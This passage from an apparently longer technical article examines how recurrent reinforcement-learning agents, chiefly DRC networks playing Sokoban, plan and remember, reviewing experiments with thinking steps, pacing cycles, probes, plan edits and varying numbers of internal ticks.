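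*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) reports similar path independence in a language model that runs a block of layers repeatedly before predicting each token. But random starting states don't always make a network's result independent of where it started. *C-voting* (2026) describes how they can encourage path independence, yet it also proposes starting a network from several random states and keeping the best answer, which can help only if some of the runs end differently.

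A common check in agents is to disturb the hidden state slightly and see whether it recovers. Li and colleagues followed pairs of runs that began a tiny distance apart while the agent interacted with its environment, and measured the average rate at which the logarithm of the distance changed over 1,000 steps. The rate was typically negative in trained agents, so the runs came together, and positive in random networks. This shows that small errors die out in trained agents, but it doesn't establish path independence, because a network with two settled plans can recover from small disturbances to either one and still never move from one to the other. Starting from another episode's state is a better test because that state may already contain the other plan.

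### Two equally good routes

Suppose that an agent stands below a block of wall with its goal directly above. The routes round the left and right sides are equally long, and the whole maze is in view. Let a single number $z$ stand for the agent's plan, positive for left and negative for right. At each tick, the network updates it by

$$z_{k+1} = \tanh(w z_k + b).$$

Here $w$ is how strongly the network maintains its current plan, and $b$ is how much better the left route is, based on what the network can observe. When the routes are equal, $b = 0$.

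If $w = 0.5$, the distance between any two runs at least halves at every tick. Both end at zero, with no preference, and something else has to break the tie. This network is path independent. If $w = 2$, the results depend on the starting value:

| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run leaning left | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Run leaning right | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.38 | −0.64 | −0.85 | −0.94 | −0.95 |
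| Distance | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 1.27 | 1.71 | 1.87 | 1.91 |

The observation shows the whole maze, and the two routes are equally good. A slight initial bias toward one route grows into a firm plan, and more ticks will not make the runs converge because the network has already settled on a route. The Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues locked into one of two equally good plans may have behaved similarly.

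The network can stay committed to a route even after the two routes stop being equally good. If a new obstacle makes the right route somewhat longer and $b$ rises to 0.3, a run that has settled on the right stays there, at about −0.91. The right-hand plan becomes unstable, and the network switches to the left, only when $b$ exceeds about 0.53. Until then, the agent follows the worse plan although it can see the better one, so a lasting difference doesn't show that the two plans are equally good.

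The same equation could describe a memory. Suppose the lamp's single flash sets the sign of $z$, positive for red and negative for green. In the dark corridor $b$ is zero, and the distance between the red and green runs follows the same curve. Measuring that distance can't distinguish the two cases, so persistence alone doesn't prove observation memory.

The effect of a swap on performance is more informative. Swapping the left and right plans does no harm while both routes are equally short, but swapping the colours sends the agent to the wrong exit. A swap can also be harmless because the agent no longer needs what it remembers, so when performance barely changes, the experimenter needs another check, such as blocking the planned route in full view. An agent that had only chosen that route should now find the other, but the new wall gives it no reason to change its record of the lamp.

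## Holding the observation fixed while the network keeps running

Resets and swaps alter the hidden state, so there is always some doubt whether the network fails because it lost information or because its new state is strange. An experimenter can avoid much of this doubt by not editing the state and instead showing the agent the same observation several times before it acts. Each repetition is a thinking step, in which the network updates its state as usual but the environment doesn't change. If the agent then plays better, the extra time helped.

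### Two forms of the test

In one form of the test, the experimenter replaces the agent's first few actions with no-ops, actions that have no effect, so the environment keeps returning the same observation. Guez and colleagues did this in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues did the same by making their agent stand still, which is one of its ordinary actions.

In the other form, the experimenter stops the environment and feeds the first observation back to the network. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used this form with a DRC(3,3) that could choose only among the four moves. (Their paper is another version of the one by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues on the same network.)

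Either way, if $s^0$ is the usual initial state and $x_0$ the first observation, $n$ thinking steps give

$$z_0 = g(s^0, x_0), \qquad z_k = g(z_{k-1}, x_0) \;\text{ for } k = 1, \dots, n, \qquad a_0 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z_n).$$

With $n = 0$ this is ordinary play. In a DRC($D$,$N$), each thinking step adds $N$ ticks.

Ten no-ops use up ten of the 120 steps in an episode and incur ten step penalties, while stopping the environment uses no steps and incurs no penalties. This difference is small in Sokoban. The choice matters more in a game like Pac-Man, where the ghosts keep moving while the player waits, so only stopping the environment holds the observation fixed.

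Since a memoryless network would respond in the same way every time, any gain from thinking steps must come through the state.

### Why a gain at the start is not observation memory

Before its first real action, the agent has seen only one observation, $x_0$. Its state $z_n$ after $n$ thinking steps depends only on $x_0$ and $n$, so it can't contain information from an earlier observation. If the agent chooses a better first action after thinking steps, the improvement can't come from remembering something no longer in view.

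This argument needs two qualifications. First, the number of repetitions, $n$, is a fact about the past, and a network might count it. Second, the argument covers only the first action. In the corridor with the lamp, an agent given thinking steps on the opening observation sees the lit lamp several times, which might fix the colour more firmly in its state. The agent would then do better at the junction because it remembers better. This can't happen in Sokoban, where the whole board stays in view.

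### How many more levels the agents solve

Guez and colleagues trained networks on unfiltered levels, then tested them on medium levels with up to ten no-ops. The no-ops helped the DRC networks solve about 5% more levels. A plain LSTM, which has no spatial layout, did not improve, so a hidden state alone isn't enough for a network to benefit from extra time.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues repeated the test with one DRC(3,3) on all 50,000 medium validation levels. The solve rate rose from 76.6% with no thinking steps to 81.3% with six, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. More steps, up to the 16 they tried, did not raise it further. Guez and colleagues found a gain of similar size using up to ten steps.

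The average conceals changes in both directions:

| Effect of six thinking steps | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Solved only with thinking steps | 6.87% |
| Solved only without them | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher return | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a lower return | 5.26% |
| Unsolved both times | 16.50% |

The agent gained about three solvable levels for every one it lost. With so many levels, the standard error of the net gain is about 0.13 points, so the random choice of levels can't explain the gain. The result still comes from a single network, which makes the five networks in the earlier study valuable.

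Much of the benefit of thinking steps comes from avoiding early mistakes. In one level, the agent without thinking steps first pushed the wrong box and then made it impossible to bring another to its target. After six thinking steps, it pushed a different box first and solved the level. Similarly, on levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it put the first three boxes on their targets later, on average, than it had without them, and the fourth one earlier. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues take this to mean that the agent sometimes acts on a greedy plan for some of the boxes, perhaps because every step reduces its reward. The size of the gain, like the loss after a reset, therefore depends on how hard it is to undo mistakes in the game.

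Harder levels also tend to need more thinking. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues computed the shortest solution of each level with A*, a standard search algorithm. The more thinking steps the agent needed to solve a level, the longer that level's shortest solution was on average. The number of positions that A* examined was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps. In the smaller DRC(1,1), they found no relationship between thinking steps and solution length, although it too solved more levels when it had more time.

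Extra thinking time helps the network only up to a point and doesn't let it extend a plan indefinitely. To test the DRC(3,3) on boards larger than 10 × 10, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced its final layers, which accept only one size of board, with a simple readout of its last recurrent layer. On most collections of human-made levels, two to four thinking steps helped a little and further steps did not add to the gain, though the agent solved one large level only after 128 steps. They also built levels in which the agent has to push boxes along a zigzag corridor. It solved these up to a size of 15 × 15 but failed on every larger one, however long it had to think. In those, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but didn't find the rest of the way.

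### What happens to the plan

Probes can show what changes during the thinking steps. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict future box pushes and how the agent would next step onto each square. They scored the probes with F1, which is high only if most predicted moves occur and most actual moves were predicted. They gave their DRC(3,3) five thinking steps in each of 1,000 episodes and used the probes to read its state after each of the 15 extra ticks. The score rose over these ticks. It also rose over 45 extra ticks in a DRC(1,9), which has one layer that runs nine times per step.

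Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found the same improvement with their own probes. The plans also grew longer, with more squares in unbroken chains leading away from the boxes. In a feed-forward network, the plan did not improve from one environment step to the next, as expected, because the network starts afresh at each step.

A higher F1 score doesn't necessarily mean a better plan. The score measures how well the probes predict what the agent later does, so it would also rise if the agent became firmly committed to a bad plan. The DRC(1,9) may be an example. Its F1 score rose, but five thinking steps enabled it to solve only 0.8% more medium levels, compared with 5.3% for a DRC(9,1). The low scores at the start may also be partly an artefact in the work of Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, who left the first five steps of each episode out of their probes' training data and so tested the probes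 on a kind of state they hadn't been trained on.

Bush and colleagues edited these plans to test whether the agent acts on them. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. A probe has a vector for each of its possible answers. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to the cell state along the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for a move along that route until the agent had made the move. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

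Depending on the layer, the edits to walking routes succeeded in 90% to 99% of levels, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. Edits to box routes succeeded in 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors. Some random vectors did much better than others, but the gap is large enough to show that the agent uses what the probes read. Because the experimenters renewed part of the edit at every step, the results don't show how long an altered plan would have lasted by itself.

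So thinking steps change the plan, and changes to the plan can alter behaviour. The agent probably solves the additional levels because thinking steps improve its plans, but neither experiment tests that whole explanation. An experimenter could test it with a partial swap, by running the agent with six thinking steps, copying only the channels that represent future moves into a run without thinking steps, and checking whether the agent still solves the additional levels.

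Bush and colleagues also have evidence from training that supports the same conclusion. They saved a copy of the agent every million training steps for the first 50 million. The copies from which probes could decode plans well also gained the most from thinking steps. Many things improve together early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the edits.

### Agents that pace

The DRC sometimes walks in a cycle, returning to the square it started from without touching a box. The agent receives a penalty for every step, and the board ends up unchanged. Only its hidden state is different, so the agent has in effect given itself extra steps to think. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this pacing. They recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps.

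They compared the plan during cycles with the plan at the same time steps in other episodes. These figures are for hard levels:

| | Cycles | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the plan (at the start, for cycles) | 51% | 68% |
| Rise in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth in plan length per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The agent therefore tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan then improves quickly, but a poor plan also has more room to improve. A score of 51% is 49 points short of perfect, and a rise of 0.96 points closes about 2% of that gap. A score of 68% is 32 points short, and a rise of 0.60 points also closes about 2%. The network may therefore be working no faster during a cycle than at any other time. A probe for detecting cycles from the hidden state also did poorly, with an F1 score of 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. Pacing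 is probably not a separate mode of operation. The network seems to compute all the time, and walking in a cycle delays the first push until the plan is better.

Two interventions support this. When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues gave the agent six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also replaced cycles of $N$ steps with $N$ thinking steps, given just as the agent was about to begin the cycle. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the path it had originally taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps, the median solution length in the unfiltered training set. In those levels, walking the cycle and seeing slightly different boards along the way made no visible difference to what the agent did next.

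They also trained new agents that could stand still for a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 per step, compared with 0.1 for moving. The lower the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents did it, while the total number of steps spent standing still or walking in cycles stayed about the same. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues conclude that most cycles are deliberate. The experiment shows that the agents don't need the movement itself. It is less clear that training preserved pacing because it gives the agents time to compute, since an agent that dithered whenever it had no good plan would also learn to dither in whichever way carried the smallest penalty.

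### When reward makes thinking worthwhile

If pacing reduces reward, we might expect training to remove it. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) analyses a general version of this problem. In its model, the agent has a thought state $\tau$ in addition to the environment's state $s$. At each step, the agent takes either an ordinary action or a thought action. A thought action changes $\tau$ to some $\tau'$, leaves $s$ unchanged and gives no reward. Later rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma < 1$ for every step, including steps spent thinking.

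In this model, an optimal policy never takes thought actions. If a policy took $k$ thought actions in state $s$ before acting from thought state $\tilde\tau$, its value would be $\gamma^k v(s, \tilde\tau)$. Taking the same ordinary action immediately would be worth more, so the policy would not be optimal.

A policy that is still improving is another matter. Let $v(s, \tau)$ be the value of continuing with the current policy. Hanna and Corrado prove that a round of policy improvement will replace an ordinary action with a thought action only if

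$$\gamma\, v(s, \tau') > v(s, \tau).$$

Thinking has to lead to a thought state from which the agent already acts better, and the improvement has to make up for the delay. The agent should stop thinking when one more step would no longer improve its actions enough to justify the added delay.

One example is a corridor of ten squares with the goal at one end. The agent has two thought states. It walks away from the goal in the first and towards it in the second. After one round of improvement, the agent switches to the second thought state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it switches only when it is far from the goal, and after ten rounds it never switches.

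Something similar happens in the DRC. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million of two billion training steps, then held steady on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones. They suggest the network develops better rules of thumb, so it needs to think on fewer levels, and also learns when to pace.

The condition for thinking can be adapted to Sokoban, where the shortest cycle takes two moves and each costs 0.1. If pacing raises the expected return from $v$ to $v'$, it pays when

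$$-0.1\,(1 + \gamma) + \gamma^2 v' > v.$$

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained with $\gamma = 0.97$. If $v = 4$, then $v'$ has to exceed about 4.46. The 10-point bonus for finishing a level is worth about 4.0 when it is 30 steps away, so two steps of pacing have to raise the agent's chance of earning it by 11 or 12 percentage points. That is a large increase for an easy level, but it is quite plausible on a level where a hasty push is likely to ruin the attempt.

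The model fits the DRC imperfectly. Hanna and Corrado assume that no reward is negative, since otherwise an agent might think only to postpone a penalty. Sokoban has penalties, although a pacing agent still incurs the main one at every step. More importantly, the model's thought state changes only when the agent takes a thought action, whereas the DRC updates its hidden state at every step. The DRC can work on its plan while it walks to the first box, so pacing is useful only when it needs more time than that.

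Hanna and Corrado also describe an experiment in which apparent thinking is a kind of memory. An agent in a small grid could output symbols that had no effect on the grid. Training by imitation had linked one symbol to walking to the lower right corner and another to walking to the upper left. When the agent then had to visit both corners in turn, it learned to output the symbol for each corner before walking there. The symbols helped because the agent's network, a transformer, had access to everything the agent had done, including the symbols it had output earlier. When Hanna and Corrado blocked the symbols, the agent learned more slowly and used runs of ordinary moves for the same purpose. For example, after moving down two or three times in a row, it tended to keep heading for the lower right corner.

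The walk itself is unlikely to act as a signal like this in most of the DRC's cycles, because in the replacement experiment the agent behaved the same way afterwards without having walked anywhere.

### Other explanations of the gain

A gain from thinking steps could also come from a warm-up effect, which involves no useful work on the puzzle. The network starts from a state of zeros and may need a few steps before its activations reach the range in which it works best. The quick levelling off at six steps would fit this. But a warm-up should take about as long on every level, and in the DRC(3,3) the levels that needed more thinking steps had longer solutions. Cycles also occur later in episodes, long after any warm-up should be over.

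A warm-up may still account for part of the gain. An experimenter could measure that part by running the network for six steps on an unrelated board, perhaps a room with the boxes already on their targets, and then switching to the real level. Warming up would help just as much as before, but computation on the unrelated board should not help the network solve the real level. The switch itself may disturb the network, so finding no gain would be harder to interpret than finding one.

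The second possibility is that the network counts steps. An agent that has seen the first board seven times may respond as though it were on the seventh step of an episode, and it may have learned to play differently by then. The count contains no information about the level, so it can't determine which box to push first or explain why probes read a more accurate plan. But it could make the agent more or less likely to act on the plan it has. The replacement of cycles by thinking steps doesn't help rule out counting, because it leaves the count unchanged. Of the three explanations, the existing evidence addresses this one least well. An experimenter who had found the channels that track time could reset them to their starting values after the thinking steps and leave everything else in place. If the gain remained, counting would not be the cause.

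Thirdly, the agent may be reacting to an action that failed. On each thinking step, the network chooses a move but the board comes back unchanged, as it would if the agent had walked into a wall. Trying something else is a sensible response, and it could break a bad habit without any planning. Both forms of the test have this weakness. Pacing is a useful comparison because the agent's moves during a cycle do take effect. The agent usually went on to do the same thing whether it had completed a cycle or spent the same time on thinking steps, so failed moves probably explain little of its behaviour. An experimenter could check further by counting only the levels where the agent had chosen to stand still anyway.

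### What a gain or its absence leaves open

An agent may compute a great deal and still gain nothing from more time. It may finish computing within a single environment step, as a feed-forward network always must. Probes could decode future box movements from Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' ResNet with an F1 score of 84.5%, although thinking steps can't change what such a network does. A recurrent agent may also have stopped making progress, like the DRC on the larger zigzag levels. Or it may already get the time it needs by pacing in circles, in which case forced thinking steps merely replace those steps.

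For similar reasons, the plain LSTM's failure to improve shows only that the LSTM, as trained, did not benefit from more time on these levels, not that its state is a memory.

A gain from thinking steps shows that the network does useful work on a fixed observation, but not that it searches by proposing possible plans and comparing them. For example, a network could solve mazes by filling in dead ends. Each layer closes any open square that has walls on three sides, unless it is the start or the goal, and treats it as a wall from then on. In a maze without loops, only the correct route eventually remains open. If a dead end is 20 squares long and the network applies nine layers per environment step, it closes nine squares before its first move, and the agent may walk into the rest. With two thinking steps, it closes the whole dead end before moving. This network never considers a route, but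 it would still gain from thinking steps and need more of them in larger mazes.

The relationship with solution length therefore can't settle whether the DRC searches. The weak relationship with the number of positions that A* examined suggests that the DRC doesn't do what A* does, though Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out that it may search with different heuristics. Watching the plan form gives better evidence. Bush and colleagues show cases in which the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the way, then switched within a few ticks to a longer route that worked. They interpret this as the agent evaluating a plan and rejecting it. The examples are suggestive, but they come from levels designed for the purpose, and a process that strengthened whichever route was most consistent with the rest of the board could look much the same.

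### Freezing the observation later in an episode

An experimenter can also hold the observation fixed in the middle of an episode, as Garriga-Alonso and colleagues did when they replaced cycles that began after the first step. The argument from the first observation no longer applies then, because the agent's state may contain information about everything it has seen so far. An improvement still most likely comes from computation if the task is fully observed, but in a partly observed task the network may be making better use of something it remembers.

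The frozen observation may also conflict with how the environment behaved during training. This is a minor problem in Sokoban, where the board changes only when the agent moves. In a game with a moving ball, a network that computes the ball's speed from successive frames would compute a speed of zero. If the agent receives several frames at once, the experimenter can avoid this by repeating the same set of frames, which still shows the ball moving.

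Like resets, thinking steps should matter less late in a level. By step 40 in Sokoban, the agent may already have made the mistake that more time would have prevented. A fair comparison runs the agent from the same saved board and state with and without thinking steps, using only boards that are still solvable.

In a task that requires memory, the same procedure measures how well the memory lasts. Suppose the experimenter stops the agent in the dark corridor and repeats the view. Nothing in that view indicates the colour of the lamp, so if the network loses the colour, it can't recover it. If a gate retains 99% of the stored signal at each step, about 61% is left after 50 repetitions. Performance at the junction may fall as a result, while an agent that is still working out a route should improve with the same repetitions.

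The two effects can occur together. In the maze with two exits, the agent might use the extra time to plan a route to the exit that the remembered colour indicates, while its record of the colour fades. The experimenter should therefore score the choice of exit separately from the length of the route.

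## Changing the number of internal ticks

An experimenter can also give a network more time by increasing $N$, the number of ticks it runs on each observation. They can train separate agents with different values of $N$, change $N$ at every step in a trained agent, or change it at only one step. Training separate agents shows what an agent can achieve once it has learned to use a given number of ticks. Changing $N$ in a trained agent shows how much the agent depends on the number it was trained with, and changing it at one step also shows when in the episode the extra time matters.

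### Thinking steps as extra ticks

For a DRC, adding thinking steps before the first action is equivalent to adding ticks. As before, $f^m(s, i)$ is the result of $m$ ticks, so an ordinary step computes $s_t = f^N(s_{t-1}, i_t)$. During thinking steps, the encoder returns the same $i_0$ each time. After $k$ thinking steps, the state is

$$z_k = f^N(z_{k-1}, i_0) = f^{2N}(z_{k-2}, i_0) = \dots = f^{N(k+1)}(s^0, i_0).$$

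The total is $N(k+1)$ ticks, not $Nk$, because the agent also runs the $N$ ticks of its ordinary first step. With $N = 3$ and $k = 6$, the total is 21 ticks, which is where Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' DRC(3,3) stopped improving. The output network takes only the top layer's output and $i_0$ as input, so the action probabilities are the same too.

The equivalence requires that the network receives only the observation. If it also receives its last action, its last reward or a clock, these inputs can change between thinking steps while $x_0$ stays the same. A stack of four frames that starts partly blank will also change, because it fills up with copies of $x_0$.

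The timing of the feedback from the top layer's output to the bottom layer also matters. In Guez and colleagues' equations, this feedback occurs at every tick, but they describe it in the main text as running from one time step to the next. If a program sent the output back only between environment steps, three ticks in one step would differ from one tick in each of three steps. The experimenter can check whether the two procedures match by running both on a few levels and comparing the action probabilities.

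Counting in ticks also makes different agents easier to compare. For Bush and colleagues' agents, five thinking steps added from 5 ticks for DRC(9,1) to 45 for DRC(1,9). Each tick passes through every layer once, so every agent received 45 extra layers of computation.

### Where the two tests differ

Thinking steps can only add ticks, and only in multiples of $N$. The experimenter can add a single tick or remove some by changing $N$ directly.

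The tests also differ when the environment changes on its own. In the version of Pac-Man that Guez and colleagues used, each ghost moves with probability 0.95 at every step, so six no-ops would allow each ghost 5.7 moves on average, while eighteen extra ticks before the first action would allow none. Extra ticks also add no step penalties and don't delay rewards, so they avoid the trade-off between better actions and later rewards that Hanna and Corrado analysed.

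Changing $N$ at every step makes the largest difference. Suppose a DRC(3,3) solves a level in 60 steps, which takes 180 ticks. Adding six thinking steps at the start raises the total to 198, whereas running 21 ticks at every step raises it to 1,260. Anything in the state that changes with each tick then changes seven times as fast relative to the environment. A channel that counts ticks to track the time limit would run far ahead of the actual step count.

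A memory can fade faster for the same reason. If a gate retains 99.7% of the signal for the lamp's colour at each tick, about 64% is left after 50 steps in the dark corridor at three ticks per step, but only about 4% at 21 ticks per step. The extra ticks might then cause the agent to choose the wrong exit. Adding ticks only at the junction would avoid most of this loss.

### Training agents with different numbers of ticks

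Guez and colleagues trained DRCs with several combinations of layers and ticks. The table gives the size of each recurrent stack. The parameter counts are estimates that assume every layer is the same size. They are based on the difference between DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1), which is 289,920 parameters for two extra layers.

| Agent | Ticks per step | Layers applied per step | Parameters in the recurrent layers | Numbers in the state |
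|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 1 | 1 | about 0.14 million | 6,400 |
| DRC(1,9) | 9 | 9 | about 0.14 million | 6,400 |
| DRC(3,3) | 3 | 9 | about 0.43 million | 19,200 |
| DRC(9,1) | 1 | 9 | about 1.30 million | 57,600 |

On unfiltered Sokoban levels, DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but reached a similar solve rate. DRC(1,9) did worse than both. Guez and colleagues also trained the two stronger designs directly on medium levels. After a billion steps, DRC(9,1) solved 94% of these levels and DRC(3,3) solved 91.5%.

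DRC(9,1), with one tick per step, therefore beat DRC(3,3), with three, but this doesn't show that ticks are of little use. Both agents apply nine layers before each move. DRC(9,1) has about three times as many recurrent parameters and carries three times as much state from one step to the next. Its layers can also learn nine different operations, while DRC(3,3) has to reuse three. Any of these differences could explain the 2.5-point gap.

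The comparison between DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) has the same problem. When Guez and colleagues tested them on levels with seven boxes instead of the four they had trained on, performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and by 18.5% for DRC(1,1). DRC(3,3) has more ticks, but also more layers and a larger state. The total parameter counts, 2.04 million for DRC(3,3) and 1.75 million for DRC(1,1), understate this difference because most of the parameters are outside the recurrent layers.

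DRC(1,9) and DRC(1,1) are the fairest pair to compare because they have the same number of parameters and the same amount of state. But the number of ticks also affects how hard a network is to train. Guez and colleagues propagated errors back through 20 environment steps, which is 20 ticks in DRC(1,1) and 180 in DRC(1,9). If DRC(1,9) performs poorly, it may be because it didn't learn to use its ticks well during training.

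The number of ticks can also change how an agent spreads its computation over an episode. In levels where Bush and colleagues decoded the plans of three agents step by step, DRC(9,1) took more environment steps to arrive at a plan than DRC(3,3) or DRC(1,9). They expected this because DRC(9,1) runs only one tick per step. Agents with different $N$ may therefore differ both in how much they compute within a step and in how much they carry between steps.

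### Recurrent steps without a carried state

One way to keep carried state out of the comparison is to start the network from zero at every environment step. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a small recurrent block:

$$c_0 = 0, \qquad c_{n+1} = \phi_n \odot c_n + (1 - \phi_n) \odot j_n.$$

Here $x$ is the encoded observation, $\phi_n = \sigma(A[x, \tanh c_n])$ is a gate with values between 0 and 1, $j_n = \tanh(B[x, \tanh c_n])$ is the new content, and $A$ and $B$ are learned linear layers. Each recurrent step replaces part of the old state with new content, and the block receives the observation at every step, as a DRC does. After the last recurrent step, an output layer produces the action or an estimate of its value. The state resets to zero at the next environment step, so the policy is memoryless, and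 any gain from more recurrent steps must come from computation within one environment step.

Ghugare and colleagues trained policies with different numbers of recurrent steps on 31 tasks. Some resemble Sokoban, except that the agent picks boxes up and puts them down instead of pushing them. Others are Lights Out puzzles, in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbours and the agent has to reach a target pattern. The other 25 are simulated navigation and manipulation tasks that the agents learn from a fixed set of recordings.

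In the hardest box and manipulation tasks, performance rose up to tenfold when the number of recurrent steps increased from one to ten. In the discrete tasks, performance often peaked at five steps, and in the navigation tasks it improved only slightly. So more steps don't always help, even when the agent was trained with them.

The study included two controls for network size. An ordinary feed-forward network had about as many parameters as the recurrent one but did less computation. A residual network (ResNet) had the same effective depth as the recurrent network but about five times as many parameters, and it did about twice as much computation. The table shows success rates on the training tasks at the end of training.

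| Task | Ten recurrent steps | ResNet | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three boxes, moved between neighbouring quadrants | 99.7% | 99.7% | 60.5% |
| Four boxes, moved between neighbouring quadrants | 99.6% | 98.8% | 34.1% |
| Four boxes, one out of place | 95.0% | 90.6% | 73.2% |
| Four boxes, two out of place | 98.9% | 82.5% | 64.3% |
| Lights Out, 3 × 3 | 100.0% | 84.2% | 0.5% |
| Lights Out, 4 × 5 | 72.3% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

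On the tasks with neighbouring quadrants, the ResNet did about as well as the recurrent network, so depth is enough there without repeating the same layers, though the recurrent network learned faster. In Lights Out, the ResNet did worse despite its depth and failed almost completely on the larger board. Reusing one set of weights seems to help in this puzzle, perhaps because it requires applying the same rule many times. The design of the block also matters, since an LSTM block did slightly better than the simple one, while repeating a residual block without gates did not bring the same gains.

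Training agents separately raises a further problem in reinforcement learning, because a better agent also collects better experience to learn from. To separate the effect of computation from the effect of better experience, Ghugare and colleagues trained a second, passive agent on the experience collected by the first, active one. Passive agents with five recurrent steps did far better than those with one, even when both learned from a one-step active agent that did badly. Most of the gain therefore came from what the network could compute. A one-step passive agent that learned from a five-step agent's experience did worse than a one-step agent that collected its own. This may be because it could not use the better data, or because learning from another agent's experience is harder in general.

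They also estimate how much the additional computation is worth at different points in an episode. Let $v_5$ be the value of following a policy with five recurrent steps. A policy with one recurrent step takes over for $n$ environment steps and then hands back control. The loss is

$$\mathrm{VoC}_n(s_0) = v_5(s_0) - \left( \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_k + \gamma^n v_5(s_n) \right),$$

where $r_k$ are the rewards during the takeover. Along successful episodes with four boxes, the loss peaked in the first half and fell towards zero as the boxes reached their places. If the two policies were trained separately, as their names in the paper suggest, this design has an advantage over cutting ticks in a single agent, because each policy runs for the number of steps it learned to use.

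Ghugare and colleagues also prove that in some fully observed tasks, any policy with a sufficiently tight time limit does arbitrarily worse than a slower one. Their proof constructs an artificial task in which each situation encodes a program, and the rewarded action is the opposite of what that program would output within a set time. Every fast policy therefore meets situations that encode the policy itself, and it chooses the wrong action in them. The theorem that an optimal memoryless policy exists still holds, because it ignores how long the policy takes to compute. With a time limit, a carried state may be useful even when the whole situation is in view, and Ghugare and colleagues suggest that this may explain why earlier work used recurrent policies on fully observed tasks.

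### Running until the answer settles

An agent can run until its answer stops changing, rather than for a number of steps chosen in advance. In an early example, *Policy Gradient With Serial Markov Chain Reasoning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2022), the agent starts with a proposed action $a_0$ and repeatedly draws a new proposal from a learned distribution $\pi^b(a' \mid a, s)$, which depends on the previous proposal $a$ and the situation $s$. The proposals form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each item depends only on the one before.

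Cetin and Celiktutan prove that if the set of actions is closed and bounded, and every revision has at least some minimum probability density, the distribution of proposals settles to the same $\pi^s(a \mid s)$ whatever the first proposal was. Because of the minimum density, two chains with different starting points can land on the same action with some fixed probability $\delta$ at each revision. The difference between their distributions after $n$ revisions is then at most $(1-\delta)^n$. With $\delta = 0.3$, it falls below 1% after 13 revisions. This is a probabilistic form of path independence, because individual proposals keep changing even after their distribution has settled.

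To decide when to stop, the agent runs several chains at once and compares the variation within each chain with the variation between them. It stops when a standard measure of this difference, which approaches 1 as the chains converge, drops below 1.1. Across 18 simulated control tasks, harder tasks generally took more revisions. On two tasks, Cetin and Celiktutan also trained agents with a fixed number of revisions. Of these, the agents with more revisions did better, and the adaptive agent performed as well as one fixed at three times the adaptive agent's average number of revisions.

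The agent can also start from actions it considered on earlier environment steps. This required considerably fewer revisions than random starting points, with only minor differences in performance. These stored actions are a simple case of cached computation. If the agent loses them, it can recover by running longer. An agent with a fixed number of ticks can't do that within the same step, so the same loss could lead to a worse action.

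### Cutting ticks from a trained network

A network can fail when run for fewer ticks even if it stores nothing between environment steps and has already computed everything it needs. Its output layer was trained on the state after $N$ ticks and may produce wrong outputs from the state after fewer.

Suppose an agent starts each step from $z_0 = 0$ and updates a single number at each tick by $z_n = (z_{n-1} + x)/2$. The observation $x$ is 1 when the left exit is open and 0.5 when the right one is. After three ticks, $z$ is about 0.88 or 0.44, and the trained output layer selects left when $z$ is above 0.65. If the agent is cut to one tick, $z$ is 0.5 or 0.25, so it always goes right. The choice didn't need the second and third ticks, since a threshold of 0.4 would separate the two cases after one.

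If performance drops with fewer ticks, the experimenter can test whether the output layer is the cause by freezing the recurrent layers and training a new output layer on the states after the smaller number of ticks. The new layer should be no larger than the old one, or it might do some of the missing computation itself. If performance recovers, the state already contained the answer and the old output layer failed to decode it. If performance doesn't recover, the later ticks probably did necessary computation, though the state may instead contain the answer in a form that a small layer can't decode.

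Comparing easy and hard positions provides another check. In Sokoban, a network needs little computation when the last box is one push from its target. If removing two ticks hurts performance as much there as in the opening position of a hard level, the network is probably failing for a general reason, such as the mismatch with its output layer.

### Running more ticks than in training

In the example with two exits, extra ticks are harmless because $z$ settles at 1 or 0.5, on either side of the threshold. A network that computes step by step need not settle like this. Suppose it extends a path from a box by one square per tick, and in training the path always reached the target on the third tick. Training then never taught the network to stop at the target, so a fourth tick may extend the path past it. If it does, the agent performs worse even though its computation is iterative. Worse performance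 with extra ticks is therefore not evidence that a network does all its work in a fixed sequence.

Researchers call this kind of deterioration overthinking, a term used in Bansal and colleagues' paper on maze-solving networks. It should be more likely in networks that receive the input only once, because errors in their activations can build up without further input to correct them. A DRC receives the observation at every tick, so it should be less prone to overthinking.

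A DRC should also tolerate additional ticks better than a network that resets its state to zero at every step. If such a network is trained with five ticks per step, training never produces the state after a sixth. A DRC(3,3) keeps its state through an episode of up to 120 steps, or 360 ticks, so its training includes long runs, though less often on an unchanged board.

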